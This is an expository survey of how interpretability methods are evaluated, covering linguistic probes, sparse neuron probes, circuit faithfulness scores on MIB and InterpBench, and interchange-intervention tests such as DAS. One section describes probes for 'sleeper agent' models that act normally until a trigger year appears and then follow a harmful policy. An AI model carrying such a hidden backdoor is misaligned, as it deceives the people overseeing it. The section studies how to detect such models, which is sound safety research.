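They tried to block obvious shortcuts. In the tense task, for example, no main verb form in the test set occurs as a main verb in the training set. Even so, a classifier that used only word frequencies scored 77.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, because a sentence's verbs tend to agree in tense. In 95.2% of test sentences, the main verb's tense was the most common one in the sentence. A high tense score therefore doesn't show that a vector encodes which verb is the main one. Averaging the word vectors did better than counting words on tense and number, but no better than chance at detecting swapped words or reversed clauses.

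The labels, which came from an automatic parser, set another limit. When a linguist checked 200 test sentences, only 85% of the tense labels were right. A probe that agreed with much more than 85% of the labels would probably be reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

Holmes, which Waldis and colleagues published in 2024, is much larger. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), which studies small and compressed language models, uses FlashHolmes, a version that needs less compute. The paper describes nearly 200 probing datasets on 66 linguistic phenomena, in five categories: 75 on syntax, 67 on semantics, 28 on discourse, and 19 each on morphology and reasoning. These counts must refer to datasets rather than phenomena, since they total 208. Syntax and semantics account for 68% of them, so a plain average over all datasets would mostly reflect those two categories,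 and a model could get much worse at morphology with little effect on its overall score.

Size doesn't remove the problem of shortcuts. The semantics category includes natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Lee and colleagues recall that models could often answer correctly on popular datasets for this task after seeing only one of the two sentences. A useful baseline is therefore a probe trained on activations from one sentence alone. If it scores nearly as well as the full probe, the test provides little evidence about inference.

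Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes to look for specific neurons. Each probe may use at most $k$ neurons from a feed-forward layer, so a probe with $k = 1$ shows how well a single neuron identifies a property. Finding the best set gets harder as $k$ grows, since a layer of 2,000 neurons has about 1.3 billion possible sets of three. The researchers first kept only the neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that finds the best set among those neurons. For larger $k$, they repeatedly trained a probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights.

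"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" (Gurnee et al., 2023) probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included the language of a text, grammatical roles and facts about people. In early layers, many features were spread over small groups of neurons that also responded to unrelated text. Middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code. Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average. As models grew, some features gained a dedicated neuron, some split into narrower features, and many did not change.

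A sparse probe's errors also suggest what a neuron represents. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns instead of all French text. Low precision with high recall suggests that it represents something broader, or has several unrelated uses. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have proved that any neuron has only one meaning, since that would require ruling out every other input that might activate it.

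### Probes on unfamiliar data

A held-out test set usually comes from the same source as the training set, so any shortcut the probe learns in training also works on the test set. Someone who wants to use a probe to warn of deception or harmful requests needs to know how it performs on a different kind of text.

MacDiarmid and colleagues ran such a test in 2024 on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then follow a harmful policy. In one case, the trigger was the year 2024 instead of 2023. They built the probe from pairs of short exchanges that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. In each pair, someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and the assistant answers yes in one exchange and no in the other. The difference between the mean activations for the two answers gave a direction for scoring new prompts.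 According to Barez and colleagues, this score separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 0.99.

The probe transfers impressively from a few generic questions, but this is weak evidence that its direction represents deception. MacDiarmid and colleagues argue that triggered and untriggered activations are so far apart that many directions would separate them. A fair control would be a probe built from pairs of answers to harmless yes-or-no questions. If it worked equally well, the original probe would still detect these sleeper agents, but there would be less reason to expect it to detect deception that arises in other ways.

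Barez and colleagues regard probes as useful for detection, but they list judging a model's safety from probing results as an inappropriate use. These positions are compatible because a warning system only needs a signal that correlates with the danger. Concluding that a model is safe because the probe detects nothing requires the probe to respond to every form of the danger, and a good score on one form can't establish that it does.

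Other results suggest that transfer can fail even when the concept stays the same. Lee and colleagues cite a refusal feature, identified from chat-formatted text, that did not generalise to ordinary web text. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, so a supervised probe might not have failed too, but the result does show that format can matter.

Paraphrasing the test set is a simple way to look for such failures. The researcher rewords each item, keeping its meaning and label, then runs the original probe without retraining it. A large drop in performance suggests that the probe depended on wording. If a word-count classifier drops by a similar amount, vocabulary is a likely explanation. The researcher can then train a new probe on some of the paraphrases and test it on the rest. If the new probe succeeds, the information is still in the activations and only the original direction failed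 to transfer. If it also fails, the network may not represent the property in a form this kind of probe can read, or the probe may have had too few training examples.

Wording is even harder to rule out when the probe is a language model. In LatentQA, researchers train a model to answer ordinary-language questions about another model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that such models can reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer the answer from it, and that recent studies found this problem severe and common. A correct answer about a model's hidden goal might then come from the instruction in its prompt. Giving an ordinary language model the same question and only the prompt would show how many of the answers can be found without the activations.

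## Scoring a circuit

A circuit is a proposed explanation of how a model produces an output, such as "Mary" after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Researchers score the circuit by disabling every connection outside it and measuring how much of the model's preference for "Mary" remains. A probe can show that the model's activations contain the two names, but not how the model gets from them to "Mary".

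### From a sentence to a faithfulness score

A connection, or edge, runs from one component to a later one. Each component reads the sum of what earlier components wrote, so researchers can swap one term in that sum and leave the rest alone. On indirect object identification (IOI), the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a counterfactual input, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to". Neither name is repeated now, so there is no single right answer. Run the model on it and save the activations.
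2. Score each edge by how much the preference for "Mary" falls when that edge alone carries its counterfactual value.
3. Keep the strongest edges, for example the top 5%. These form the circuit.
4. Run the model on the original sentence with every other edge patched to its counterfactual value.
5. Compare the result with the full model's.

The usual measure $m$ is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. Mueller and colleagues, who built the MIB benchmark, define faithfulness as

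$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every edge patched. Suppose the full model scores 4 and the empty circuit scores 0.5. A circuit that scores 3.3 has a faithfulness of 2.8/3.5, or 0.8. A circuit that leaves out the components that push towards "John" might score 4.7, for a faithfulness of 1.2.

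Step 2 is the expensive one, because exact scores need a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all of them from a handful of runs:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (a_u - a_u')^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

The first factor is the change in component $u$'s output between the two sentences. The second is the slope of $m$ with respect to the input of component $v$.

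The estimate can fail when the slope changes between the original and counterfactual activations. Suppose an activation is 3 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual, and $m$ rises with it only up to 1, then stays flat. Patching lowers $m$ by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, which average the slope over points between the two values. At 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4 the slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying by 3 gives 1.2, close to the true drop of 1. One version, EAP-IG-inputs, moves the word embeddings gradually from one sentence to the other and lets the network compute the rest. EAP-IG-activations does the same at each layer separately, which takes longer.

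### MIB's tasks and models

MIB applies this procedure to four tasks, one of which has an easy and a hard part. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because researchers had studied them heavily. They also included two less studied tasks, because methods developed on the same few tasks may only work on those tasks.

| Task | Example | Training items | Private test items | Models scored |
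|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | The sentence about Mary and John | 10,000 | 1,000 | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 51,800 | 2,000 | Llama |
| Colour questions (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options | 110 | 50 | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC Easy | School science questions with four options | 2,251 | 1,188 | Gemma, Llama |
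| ARC Challenge | Harder questions of the same kind | 1,119 | 586 | Llama |

MIB normally scores methods only on models that get at least 75% of a task right. Llama gets only 71% of IOI sentences right when it can write any word, but it always ranks the right name above the wrong one, which is the comparison $m$ makes. Gemma and Qwen split numbers into single digits, so MIB leaves them out of the arithmetic task.

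MIB's fixed counterfactuals give an arithmetic question different numbers, and may move the right answer to a multiple-choice question from D to C.

Circuits can consist of edges, whole components or single neurons, so MIB measures every circuit's size in edges. A component counts as all of its outgoing edges, and a neuron counts as its share of its component's outgoing edges. Researchers measure faithfulness at sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the network's edges.

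### CPR and CMD

Faithfulness at one size depends on where the researcher stops adding edges. Mueller and colleagues therefore score the whole curve of faithfulness against size, in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best.

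Take two methods, each measured at five sizes:

| Share of edges kept | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| Method 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

The trapezoidal rule multiplies each gap between sizes by the average height at its two ends and adds the products. For Method 1, the CPR is 0.03 + 0.09 + 0.405 + 0.625 = 1.15. Method 1's heights differ from 1 by 1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.5 and 0, so its CMD is 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.105 + 0.125 = 0.33. The same calculations give Method 2 a CPR of 0.79 and a CMD of 0.21.

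Method 1 scores better on CPR, and Method 2 scores better on CMD. Method 1 finds the components that increase the model's preference for "Mary", and its circuits show a stronger preference than the full model does. Method 2's circuits behave more like the model. The two scores can rank the methods differently only if a curve rises above 1, because otherwise CPR and CMD add up to 1.

Both curves could come from the same edge scores. Keeping the edges with the highest signed scores adds those that push towards "John" late, which produces a curve like Method 1's. Keeping the edges with the largest absolute scores adds them early. Mueller and colleagues use the first rule when they report CPR and the second when they report CMD, so a method's CPR and CMD are measured on different circuits.

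Both areas also give half their weight to circuits with more than 50% of the edges, which are too big for anyone to read. But a low CMD still implies a fairly small circuit. If faithfulness rises linearly from 0 to 1 and stays there, CMD is half the circuit size at which faithfulness reaches 1, so a CMD of 0.03 corresponds to about 6% of the edges.

### Results on MIB

The table gives a selection of MIB's public test results, for the two smallest models.

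| Method | CMD: GPT-2, IOI | CMD: Qwen, IOI | CMD: Qwen, colours | CPR: GPT-2, IOI | CPR: Qwen, IOI | CPR: Qwen, colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
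| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.17 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Neuron scores (NAP-IG) | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

The learned mask is found by training a set of switches to remove as many edges as possible while preserving the model's output. The information flow routes method compares what one component writes with what a later one reads, without any intervention. This method beats choosing edges at random in most cases but falls well short of EAP-IG.

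EAP-IG-inputs does best on average. On Llama, its CMD is 0.01 for IOI and rounds to zero for arithmetic, but rises to 0.14 for colour questions, 0.11 for ARC Easy and 0.22 for ARC Challenge. Apparently, either the harder multiple-choice tasks involve more of the network or the method is worse at finding the right part of it, and CMD can't distinguish the two. On Gemma, the method's CPR for IOI is 3.20, so the preference for the right name is about three times as strong in its circuits as in the full model. Such circuits are useful for finding what helps the model answer, but they don't describe its normal behaviour well.

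Circuits made of neurons usually score badly, because including one neuron counts as including a share of all its outgoing edges. The colour questions are an exception, with NAP-IG reaching a CPR of 1.87 on Llama, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs.

It seems odd that exact patching did worse than its approximations. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain some of the gap. They also note that patching components one at a time can miss redundant ones. Suppose two heads each detect the repeated "John" and either one is enough. Patching one has no effect while the other still works, so both score zero and the circuit omits them, although the model fails without both. Approximate methods also score edges one at a time, so this limitation alone can't explain why they did better.

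### The 2025 competition

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task. One team averaged the edge scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and edge pruning. Edge pruning is a slower method that learns which edges to remove, and the team initialised it with EAP-IG's scores. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports CPRs for this hybrid of 2.43 on IOI with GPT-2, 1.88 on IOI with Qwen and 1.19 on colour questions with Qwen. These were the highest CPRs for those three combinations of task and model, but the team submitted results for no others.

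A second team kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how they chose edges. Because an edge's score can be positive on some examples and negative on others, the team resampled the training data many times and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for positive edges, and replaced the usual step-by-step selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. Compared with EAP-IG-inputs, this raised CPR in seven of nine combinations. CMD improved in three, stayed the same in three and got worse in three, including a rise from 0.14 to 0.45 on colour questions with Llama.

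The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output. On IOI, their CMD was 0.02 with GPT-2 but 0.57 with Qwen, not far below the 0.72 of random edges. A method developed on IOI, a task often studied in GPT-2, can therefore fail on the same task in another model.

The improvements may be smaller than they look. The captions in *Findings* describe all the scores as private test results, but the baseline figures match those Mueller and colleagues published for the public test. On IOI with GPT-2, the hybrid's 2.43 is 0.13 above exact patching's public score of 2.30, but only 0.04 above its private score of 2.39. On IOI with Qwen, the lead over EAP-IG-inputs shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. Exact patching also had a private CMD of 0.01 on IOI with GPT-2, which none of the entries matched.

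The organisers didn't measure computing time either. Averaging four methods takes at least as much computing time as running all four, so a fair comparison would give each single method that much time too, for instance to use more examples.

### Networks with a planted circuit

A faithful circuit may still contain the wrong edges. Checking the edges themselves requires a network with a known circuit.

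Tracr, a tool from 2023, compiles short programs into transformers. These networks are unnatural, as described earlier, so Gupta and colleagues train a new transformer to follow the design of each one, with extra attention heads that should play no part in the computation. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 85 of these trained networks, plus one that implements a simplified version of the published IOI circuit. In that network, one head finds the repeated name, a second passes it on, and a third raises the logits of all the other names.

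The training builds on an earlier method, interchange intervention training. Researchers assign each variable in the blueprint to a component in the new network. They then swap the variable's value between two inputs in the blueprint, make the same swap in the network, and penalise any difference in output.

This test can miss components that the network uses but the supposed circuit leaves out. Suppose the blueprint computes $3x + 2$, with $3x$ as its variable. The network could have one component that holds $3x$, two unassigned components that hold $x$ and $-x$, and an output that adds all three and then 2. The output is right on every input, and swapping the $3x$ component always has the expected effect. But swapping only the $x$ component changes the output, so the network uses it even though it isn't in the supposed circuit.

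Gupta and colleagues use strict interchange intervention training to keep components outside the circuit from affecting the output. This method also swaps those components during training and penalises any change from the correct output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result on all the validation data. Without the strict step, components outside the circuit often had large effects.

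A method under test then ranks all the edges in a network and is scored by its AUROC for telling the true circuit's edges from the rest. On the 16 main networks, ACDC, which patches edges and drops those with little effect, did significantly better than EAP and two methods based on learned masks. The researchers found no significant difference between ACDC and EAP with integrated gradients. They conclude that the two are equally good on these networks, but a test on 16 networks could easily miss a modest difference.

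Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, because a method that fails on such simple networks should also fail on large language models. EAP gives a reason to doubt this, since it fails on InterpBench but often gets a CMD close to the best on ordinary models in MIB. Its failure may come from how the researchers trained the InterpBench networks. EAP relies on slopes, which they found were unusually small in these networks, possibly because the networks had been trained to perfection.

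MIB includes one such network, which Mueller and colleagues trained on IOI. The methods rank quite differently by AUROC on this network than by faithfulness.

| Method | AUROC on the planted circuit | CMD: GPT-2, IOI |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP, patching with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP, patching with counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
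| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching has the best CMD here but the worst AUROC. One small network is weak evidence, and the random scores averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths may be chance. But the gap between 0.28 and 0.81 is too large to be chance. A high faithfulness score on GPT-2 is not good evidence that a method would find the right edges in another network.

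Besides being small and performing a single task, these networks have a clear boundary between the components that matter and those that don't. In an ordinary language model, many components may each contribute a little, in which case there is no definite list of true edges from which to compute an AUROC.

### How the choice of patch changes the score

Every faithfulness score depends on what replaces the edges outside the circuit. In the IOI example, the two sentences are identical until "John" becomes "Bob". Activations never depend on later tokens, so those before that point are identical too, and patching them changes nothing. Leaving out a head that works only in the first clause therefore doesn't lower faithfulness, even if the model couldn't answer without that head. If the counterfactual changed every name, the same head might be essential.

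Mueller and colleagues accept that the counterfactual largely defines the task, and cite Miller, Chughtai and Saunders's 2024 paper *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* on this point. In their example, replacing a name with a random one changes the task from naming the indirect object to preferring it over a random name. MIB fixes the counterfactuals, which makes the methods comparable but doesn't make the resulting circuit correct for other counterfactuals.

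The choice of patch also matters when searching for a circuit. EAP's CMD on IOI with GPT-2 was 0.03 when edges were scored with counterfactual activations and 0.29 when they were scored with average activations. MIB evaluates all circuits with counterfactual patches, so the counterfactual version had the advantage of using the same kind of patch in the search as in the test. It lost this advantage on the planted circuit, where the test only checks the edges.

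Setting activations to zero is another common choice, but it can make a component look important even if its output never varies. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every input, and later components have adjusted to that constant. Swapping its value between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes the output. Gupta and colleagues found in InterpBench that components outside the planted circuit had no effect when patched with their average values but did when set to zero. They suggest that either the planted circuits aren't entirely correct or zero patches are unreliable. Their training penalty allows constant contributions, so both explanations could be right. A constant belongs in the circuit if the explanation is meant to cover everything needed to produce the answer, but not if it is meant to cover only how the answer varies.

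### Testing a circuit against chance

A faithfulness of 0.8 sounds high, but it needs a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of a circuit into statistical tests:

- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The circuit passes unless the data show that its chance of winning is outside 40 to 60%.
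- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the rest of the model's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores. If they are still related, some of the mechanism lies outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant edge matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove edges from those.

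The tests covered two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained transformers. The induction circuit completes repeated text, such as "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of Python code. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
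|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test, IOI and greater-than, come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of the edges of the IOI circuit without making either less faithful.

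All four discovered circuits did much better than chance. The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. That comparison is easier than it sounds, because almost any circuit with the essential edges would beat a random one. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, the circuit includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

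The strict tests can fail a good circuit and pass a bad one. A circuit that always scored 2.99 when the model scored 3.00 would fail the equivalence test because it would never outscore the model. A circuit that scored 6 on half the examples and 0 on the rest would pass, and its average faithfulness would also be 1 if the empty circuit scored 0. Measuring the difference on each example and then averaging, as Shi and colleagues do in their other tests, would reveal the mismatch.

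Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no violation, which is more likely with little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the tests miss a violation.

On IOI and greater-than, they unexpectedly found that patching the entire model with counterfactual activations did less damage than patching only the circuit. This is likely because patching everything amounts to running the model normally on the counterfactual sentence, while patching part of it mixes activations that never occur together. The effect disappeared when they patched with zeros instead. They conclude that measuring the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

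### When several circuits pass

The example with two heads that each detect the repeated "John" also shows that different circuits can be equally faithful. A circuit with the first head and a circuit with the second both score 1, but they place the detection in different parts of the network. Méloux and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they enumerated every circuit in their tiny networks.

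One reply is that faithfulness is too weak a requirement, and a circuit should also be complete, containing everything that contributes. Then both heads belong in the circuit and the conflict disappears. But completeness is hard to measure. Mueller and colleagues say they can't practically compute it without knowing the true circuit, which is one reason they added the planted network. Some researchers remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the model fails, but removing only part of a circuit can also make a model fail.

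Completeness also conflicts with minimality. A circuit with only one of the two heads fails the independence test because the other head can still perform the task after the circuit is removed, while a circuit with both heads fails the minimality test because removing either one changes nothing. Since no circuit in this network can pass both tests, some of the failures on GPT-2 may reflect backup components, which earlier work has found in that model, and not just mistakes in the proposed circuits.

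Another reply is to claim less, as He and colleagues do when they certify only that some small set of components carries the answer. This weaker claim is enough to tell whether a behaviour is concentrated in a few places, but not to ensure that disabling one circuit will remove it, since another may take over.

Neither reply addresses the other half of Méloux and colleagues' result, that two different algorithms passed the causal tests on the same network. A list of edges doesn't specify what each component computes, so even a faithful, complete and minimal circuit could fit more than one account of how the model finds "Mary".

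## Scoring a claim about an internal variable

Suppose the claim is that certain activations in a network hold the carry digit. To test it, researchers write down an algorithm in which the carry is a named step, called a causal variable. They then replace those activations with the ones the network produces on a different input, and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. This replacement is called an interchange intervention.

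### One swap and its score

Mueller and colleagues use the carry in two-digit addition as an example in MIB. The proposed algorithm adds the units, carries 1 if they come to 10 or more, then adds the tens and the carry. The base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47.

1. Run the algorithm on the base, but with the source's carry. The base has a carry of 1, because 7 + 5 is 12, and the source has a carry of 0. The units digit is still 2 and the tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0, so the algorithm returns 32 instead of 42.
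2. Run the network on the source and save the activations that supposedly hold the carry.
3. Run the network on the base with the saved activations in place of its own.
4. Check whether the network answers 32.

A swap with no effect would leave the answer at 42, and a swap that copied everything about the source would give 77. The network should answer 32 only if the swap changes the carry and nothing else.

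Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[N_{b \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{b \leftarrow s}(b)\right]$$

$D$ is the set of base and source pairs, $N_{b \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's answer after the swap, and $A_{b \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the algorithm's.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory behind this measure doesn't specify which swaps to test. The choice affects how well a useless method scores. Half of MIB's addition pairs are random, and the other half, such as 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, always change the carry. In about half of the random pairs, both sums have the same carry, so the right answer after the swap is the original one. A swap that does nothing is therefore correct on about a quarter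 of all pairs. Swapping random directions scored 26% in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026).

A useless method would score even higher if more pairs required no change. *PLOT* (2026) therefore reports separate accuracies for pairs that change the variable and pairs that don't.

### Choosing which directions to swap

A variable may be spread over many neurons, so MIB lets each method express the activation vector in its own coordinates before the swap. These can be raw neurons, principal components or an SAE's feature activations. Mueller and colleagues then train a mask, a set of on-off switches, to select the coordinates whose swap best reproduces the algorithm's answers. All three methods therefore use labelled examples to choose features, but not to create them.

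Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the labelled examples to learn the coordinates as well. It rotates the activation space so that $k$ of the new axes hold the variable. If the columns of $P$ are those axes, perpendicular and of length 1, the swap is

$$h' = h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source activations. The swap copies the difference between them along the $k$ axes and leaves everything else as it was. Training starts from random axes. The researcher performs swaps on training pairs, measures how much probability the network gives the algorithm's answer, and adjusts $P$ by gradient descent to raise it. The network's own weights stay fixed.

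Geiger and colleagues designed DAS to replace a brute-force search over groups of neurons, which was slow and could miss the best match. In one early test, a small network judged whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, meaning that the objects matched in both pairs or in neither. DAS found directions with an IIA of 100%.

### CausalGym and RAVEL

Two benchmarks from 2024 compared DAS with other methods. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) used 29 linguistic contrasts, such as singular and plural subjects, which take different verb forms. Every method supplied a direction to swap, so the benchmark could score a probe, a difference of means and DAS in the same way. The score was the change in the log odds of the source's next word over the base's. If the log odds of "are" over "is" rose from −3 to 1, the score was 4.

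DAS clearly scored highest, with a median score at each of nine model sizes between two and three times that of copying the whole activation vector. But Arora and colleagues suspected that DAS benefited from training on the model's outputs, so they also measured selectivity, using a control task with arbitrary labels. By that measure, DAS scored higher than copying the whole vector on the median task only in the two smallest models.

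A coding error also influenced the original ranking. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that the released code mixed up the base and source word positions, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. When they fixed it, probes and the difference of means did nearly as well as the whole-vector swap on those tasks. DAS still scored highest.

CausalGym rewards any shift towards the source's answer, even if the swap changes much else. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) added a penalty for side effects, as in the Paris and Tokyo test that SAEBench adopted. Of the five families of methods it tested on Llama2-7B, the best was a version of DAS trained both to change the chosen attribute and to preserve the others.

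RAVEL and CausalGym are now mainly of historical interest. MIB includes RAVEL's questions about the country, continent and language of cities, and papers on newer methods report scores on that version. CausalGym's published ranking needs the corrections above before anyone uses it to choose a method.

### What MIB found

MIB tests the carry, the three attributes of cities, and the position and letter of the right option in multiple-choice questions. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the source question uses K, B, Q and D, with the fourth option correct. Swapping in the source's position should make the model answer "A", the fourth letter in the base, while swapping in the source's letter should make it answer "D".

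The table gives IIA on Llama-3.1 8B as an average over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The multiple-choice columns use the simple colour questions. The random directions come from Muratore and Mathis.

| Method | Option's position | Option's letter | Carry | City's continent | City's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 94 (100) | 54 (65) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 86 (100) | 47 (58) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) |
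| Principal components | 53 (74) | 65 (99) | 37 (56) | 62 (74) | 48 (54) |
| SAE features | 58 (65) | 80 (99) | 38 (55) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 77 (100) | 35 (45) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) |
| Random directions | 33 (33) | 16 (31) | 26 (26) | | |

Across all tasks and models scored with IIA, DAS had a higher average IIA across layers than neurons in 17 of 18 comparisons. SAE features had a lower average than neurons in all 16 comparisons that included them. MIB also tests the position and identity of the repeated name in GPT-2's IOI task, using squared error instead of IIA. DAS had the lowest error on both, though for position its error was only slightly lower than that of neurons (2.20 versus 2.22).

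The city scores look better than they are because a method that does nothing gets about 50%, since half of the questions ask about an attribute that the swap should leave alone. Copying the whole vector also gets about half right, because it changes every attribute at once. DAS's best score for the country, 64%, is only 28% of the way from 50% to a perfect score, and the SAE's 57% is 14% of the way.

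The carry scores are low for every method. Mueller and colleagues report that Gemma-2 performs at chance on this task and Llama shows only faint signs of success. A low IIA could mean that the models have no carry variable or that they store it in a form these methods can't isolate. The carry scores also differ between published versions of MIB. The table uses the latest version's scores, which Muratore and Mathis could reproduce from the released code.

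DAS's success is unsurprising because it creates its features to maximise the agreement that the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that find features without labels. SAEs fall well short of it. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) uses another method that needs no labels, which describes activations by their local geometry instead of one global set of directions. On MIB's city questions, its features beat SAEs and principal components by 3 to 16 points, and beat neurons in five of six cases. MIB's negative result for the SAEs it tested therefore does not apply to all features learned without labels.

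### Higher scores since MIB

In the 2025 shared task, one team entered two extensions of DAS. One passed the features through a simple nonlinear function, and the other added a small neural network during training. On Llama, the simpler version raised the layer average from 75 to 84 for the continent, 58 to 70 for the country and 63 to 72 for the language. On the carry, it scored 53 and DAS scored 54. The version with the extra network gave almost the same results on cities. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* calls these gains significant, but warns that a flexible method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model.

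Muratore and Mathis's method trains on the model's own probabilities without using the algorithm. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the training targets come from the probabilities the model gives those answers. The method first appeared to beat DAS on several tasks, but DAS caught up when given the same data and training time. MIB's published DAS scores are therefore below what DAS can achieve, and a new method can beat them just by training for longer.

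Their experiments on science questions also show a problem with using correct answers as the standard. They trained one set of directions on the correct answers and another on the model's own answer probabilities. In the 111 test pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly, the swap transferred its wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the directions trained on the model's probabilities, but only 72.1% with those trained on correct answers. On MIB's score, which excludes questions the model gets wrong, the directions trained on correct answers were slightly ahead, at 71.5% to 70.0%. MIB can therefore score directions that fit the task higher than directions that better capture what the model does.

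### Whether a swap creates its own effect

Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that a learned direction may work only through a dormant pathway. Swapping the direction they found in one of GPT-2's feed-forward layers reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, but copying the layer's entire activation vector slightly increased that preference.

One possible explanation is that the layer holds two copies of the information whose effects normally cancel, and the swap changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is mathematically equivalent to a dormant pathway, but they find it implausible as an account of the model because, they argue, such a pair should exist in nearly every feed-forward layer between two components that share a feature.

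In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) answer that these directions are real facts about the network. They also show that Makelov and colleagues' test for an illusion can reject a good direction. The test removes the part of the direction that can't affect the output and checks whether the swap still works.

In a network with hidden layer $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, only the third unit carries the signal to the output, so the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ should pass the test. Swapping along it from $x = 1$ to $x = 5$ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But swapping along only the part of this direction that can affect the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, gives just 1.8, so the direction would fail the test as an illusion.

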